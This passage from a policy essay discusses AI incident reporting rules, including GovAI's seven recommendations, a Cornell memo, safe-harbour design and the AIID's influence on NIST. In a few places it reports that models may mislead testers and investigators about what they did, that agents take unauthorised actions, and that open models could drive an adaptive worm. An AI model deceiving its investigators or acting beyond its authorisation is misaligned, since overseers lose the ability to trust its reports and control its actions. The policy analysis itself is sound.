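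The focus on training and testing also leaves out much of the time when harm occurs. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that checks before release cannot prevent every incident, because models may show unexpected abilities afterwards and people use them in so many settings. The October guidance may apply to companies that deploy agents, but it was written mainly for the laboratories.

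### Proposals to widen the rules

GovAI's policy brief, which Zaheed Kara wrote in September 2026, starts from the observation that the public learned of recent incidents only from independent research and from disclosures by AI firms, the companies they had breached, and government evaluators. That does not prove that nobody had filed an official report, since most such reports are confidential. It does mean that the public could not rely on the reporting laws to hear of these events. The brief makes seven recommendations:

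1. Make companies report near misses as well as incidents.
2. Include incidents during training, testing and a company's internal use of its models.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events.
4. Make it easier to establish which agent was responsible for an action.
5. Specify what data developers must keep.
6. Test safe harbour arrangements that encourage early and candid reports.
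7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would bring the Hugging Face breach and the visa forms within the rules. Under the third and fifth, an independent investigator with the company's logs could find out what the system did, which the AIID's editors cannot do.

Hoefer makes a good argument for reporting near misses, because a collection of close calls can show which controls nearly fail repeatedly, which is more than the one failure an accident reveals. The obvious objection is volume. Agents take many small unauthorised actions, and an agency that received reports of all of them might end up with a backlog like MITRE's in CVE's early years. A severity scale would help, so its absence from the federal guidance is a practical problem. For small events, it might be enough for companies to keep their own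 logs and send in periodic counts.

In a memo published through Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, J. Nathan Matias and Baobao Zhang say they think that rules aimed at a few large developers miss much of the danger. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. The 1988 worm was easier for Berkeley's programmers to study because it was one program that behaved the same way everywhere. The developer of a downloadable model usually cannot see what other people do with it, so requiring only the developer to report incidents will not produce a report. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover everyone in the supply chain, including companies that adapt or deploy the model.

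They also criticise the use of computing power as a threshold. A modest model that can browse the web, control a computer and act without supervision may do more damage than a larger one that only answers questions. They would judge risk by a system's autonomy, its tools and where it is used. This is more sensible in principle but much harder to administer. A regulator can estimate the computing power that went into a model, but the same agent may be harmless in one company and dangerous in another. New York could combine the two approaches by keeping the threshold for developers' duties and adding a lighter duty for those who run agents in risky settings.

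Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, which rewards results. Matias and Zhang also argue that this gives a model an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that no reliable method yet exists to minimise the problem. If they are right, investigators should not rely much on a model's own account of what it did. Independent logs are better evidence, and the federal guidance calls for tamper-resistant ones.

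GovAI's seven recommendations would mostly improve what companies and investigators tell governments, and none creates a way for affected people to report. Matias and Zhang come closer by calling for cheaper and easier reporting, but their memo is also mainly about AI agents. CSET had already gone further in 2024, recommending that companies be required to report to an independent body that would also accept voluntary and citizen reports. A tenant misled by a chatbot could have filed a citizen report under that system.

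### Candid reports and legal liability

A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor needs the same information to prove a case. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to write as little as possible. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting altogether, and they want strong standards for disclosing and reducing conflicts of interest.

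The safe harbour GovAI has in mind would protect the companies that report, unlike the kind discussed earlier, which protects outside researchers from those companies. Aviation has long had similar protection. Pilots who send a confidential report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System can avoid some penalties for unintended violations, and the system has gathered a huge number of reports about close calls.

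A pilot who reports a mistake is usually one of the people it could have killed, but an AI company that reports a harmful chatbot is often describing an injury to somebody else, who may want compensation. If a safe harbour kept the company's report and everything in it out of court, the company would gain legal protection just by telling the government, and the families now suing OpenAI could lose their best evidence.

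A law can protect an incident report without protecting the facts in it. After a US air accident, litigants cannot use the investigators' final report in a damages suit, but they can still collect maintenance records and question witnesses. An AI rule could work the same way if companies had to preserve their logs, as GovAI recommends, and courts could order them to hand those logs over. A company should lose the protection if it reports late or leaves out something important. Such a rule would give companies a reason to report, but it would not remove the conflict, because the government could still use a report to decide where to look.

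### What the rules took from volunteers

The EU's deadlines come from its 2017 rules on medical devices, which already required manufacturers to report serious incidents within 15 days, deaths within 10 and serious threats to public health within 2. The AI Act uses the same term, "serious incident", and the same three numbers. SB 53's legislative findings refer to an expert group that California's governor convened, and there is no visible sign of a volunteer database in its text or in New York's rules. Laws rarely list their sources, so this is weak evidence that lawmakers ignored the volunteers. But the definitions don't resemble the AIID's either, and legislators who had started from its entries are unlikely to have written a threshold that excludes nearly all of them.

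The influence of volunteer records shows most clearly in whom NIST consulted. Sean McGregor of the AIID gave a presentation at NIST's May 2026 workshop, which drew more than 400 participants. He divided the field into accidents, security incidents and misuse, and raised common data fields and incident naming as issues for NIST. He also warned that the volume of misuse was "approaching an infinity". NIST published its report on the workshop in November.

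The report's scope is close to McGregor's division, but he probably did not supply it, since NIST's own slides at the same workshop already separated attacks on AI from misuse and malfunction. More likely, both drew on vocabulary that was common by then, some of which the AIID may have helped to spread. Security specialists had at least as much opportunity to shape the discussion. For instance, NIST's (2026) programme includes a talk by Robert Saul, who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, on how to adapt standard security procedures for attacks on AI models.

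The control-incident definition clearly draws on cybersecurity. It is compared with NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident, which comes from federal law, and the accompanying practices are linked to NIST's security framework throughout. Incident response in that field goes back at least to the 1988 worm and the founding of CERT/CC. The volunteers who contributed to it were mostly hackers and system administrators, and the harms they recorded were break-ins.

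ISO/IEC 25870, an international standard now being written, could show a more direct influence. It will specify what information an AI incident report should contain. In a presentation at the workshop, NIST listed the frameworks analysed for it so far, which included CVE, US reporting systems for medical products and unsafe consumer goods, the EU's AI Act and SB 53. No volunteer record of AI harms was on the list, although the AIID traces the ISO project back to a framework it helped lay the groundwork for. CVE, which grew out of arguments over names on Bugtraq, may therefore influence the standard more than a decade of AI incident reports does.

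In Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), other participants suggested features that volunteer databases lack. They included a compulsory repository under federal oversight, with first-hand reports that somebody could investigate, and an anonymous channel for whistleblowers and engineers, who know things that never reach a newspaper. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI developers, published *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It separated formal reports, which go to a designated public authority, from the continuing exchange of safety information, which includes civil society.

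The closest anyone came to formalizing the AIID was a January 2025 proposal from ARI, a US advocacy group. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) called for a voluntary reporting hub, inspired by the AIID and run by the federal government. Contributors could have revealed their names only to the hub's staff, and NIST's researchers would have analysed the reports. Under the October 2026 guidance, reports also go to NIST, along with the NSA and CISA, but the organisations that build and test the agents are expected to submit them.
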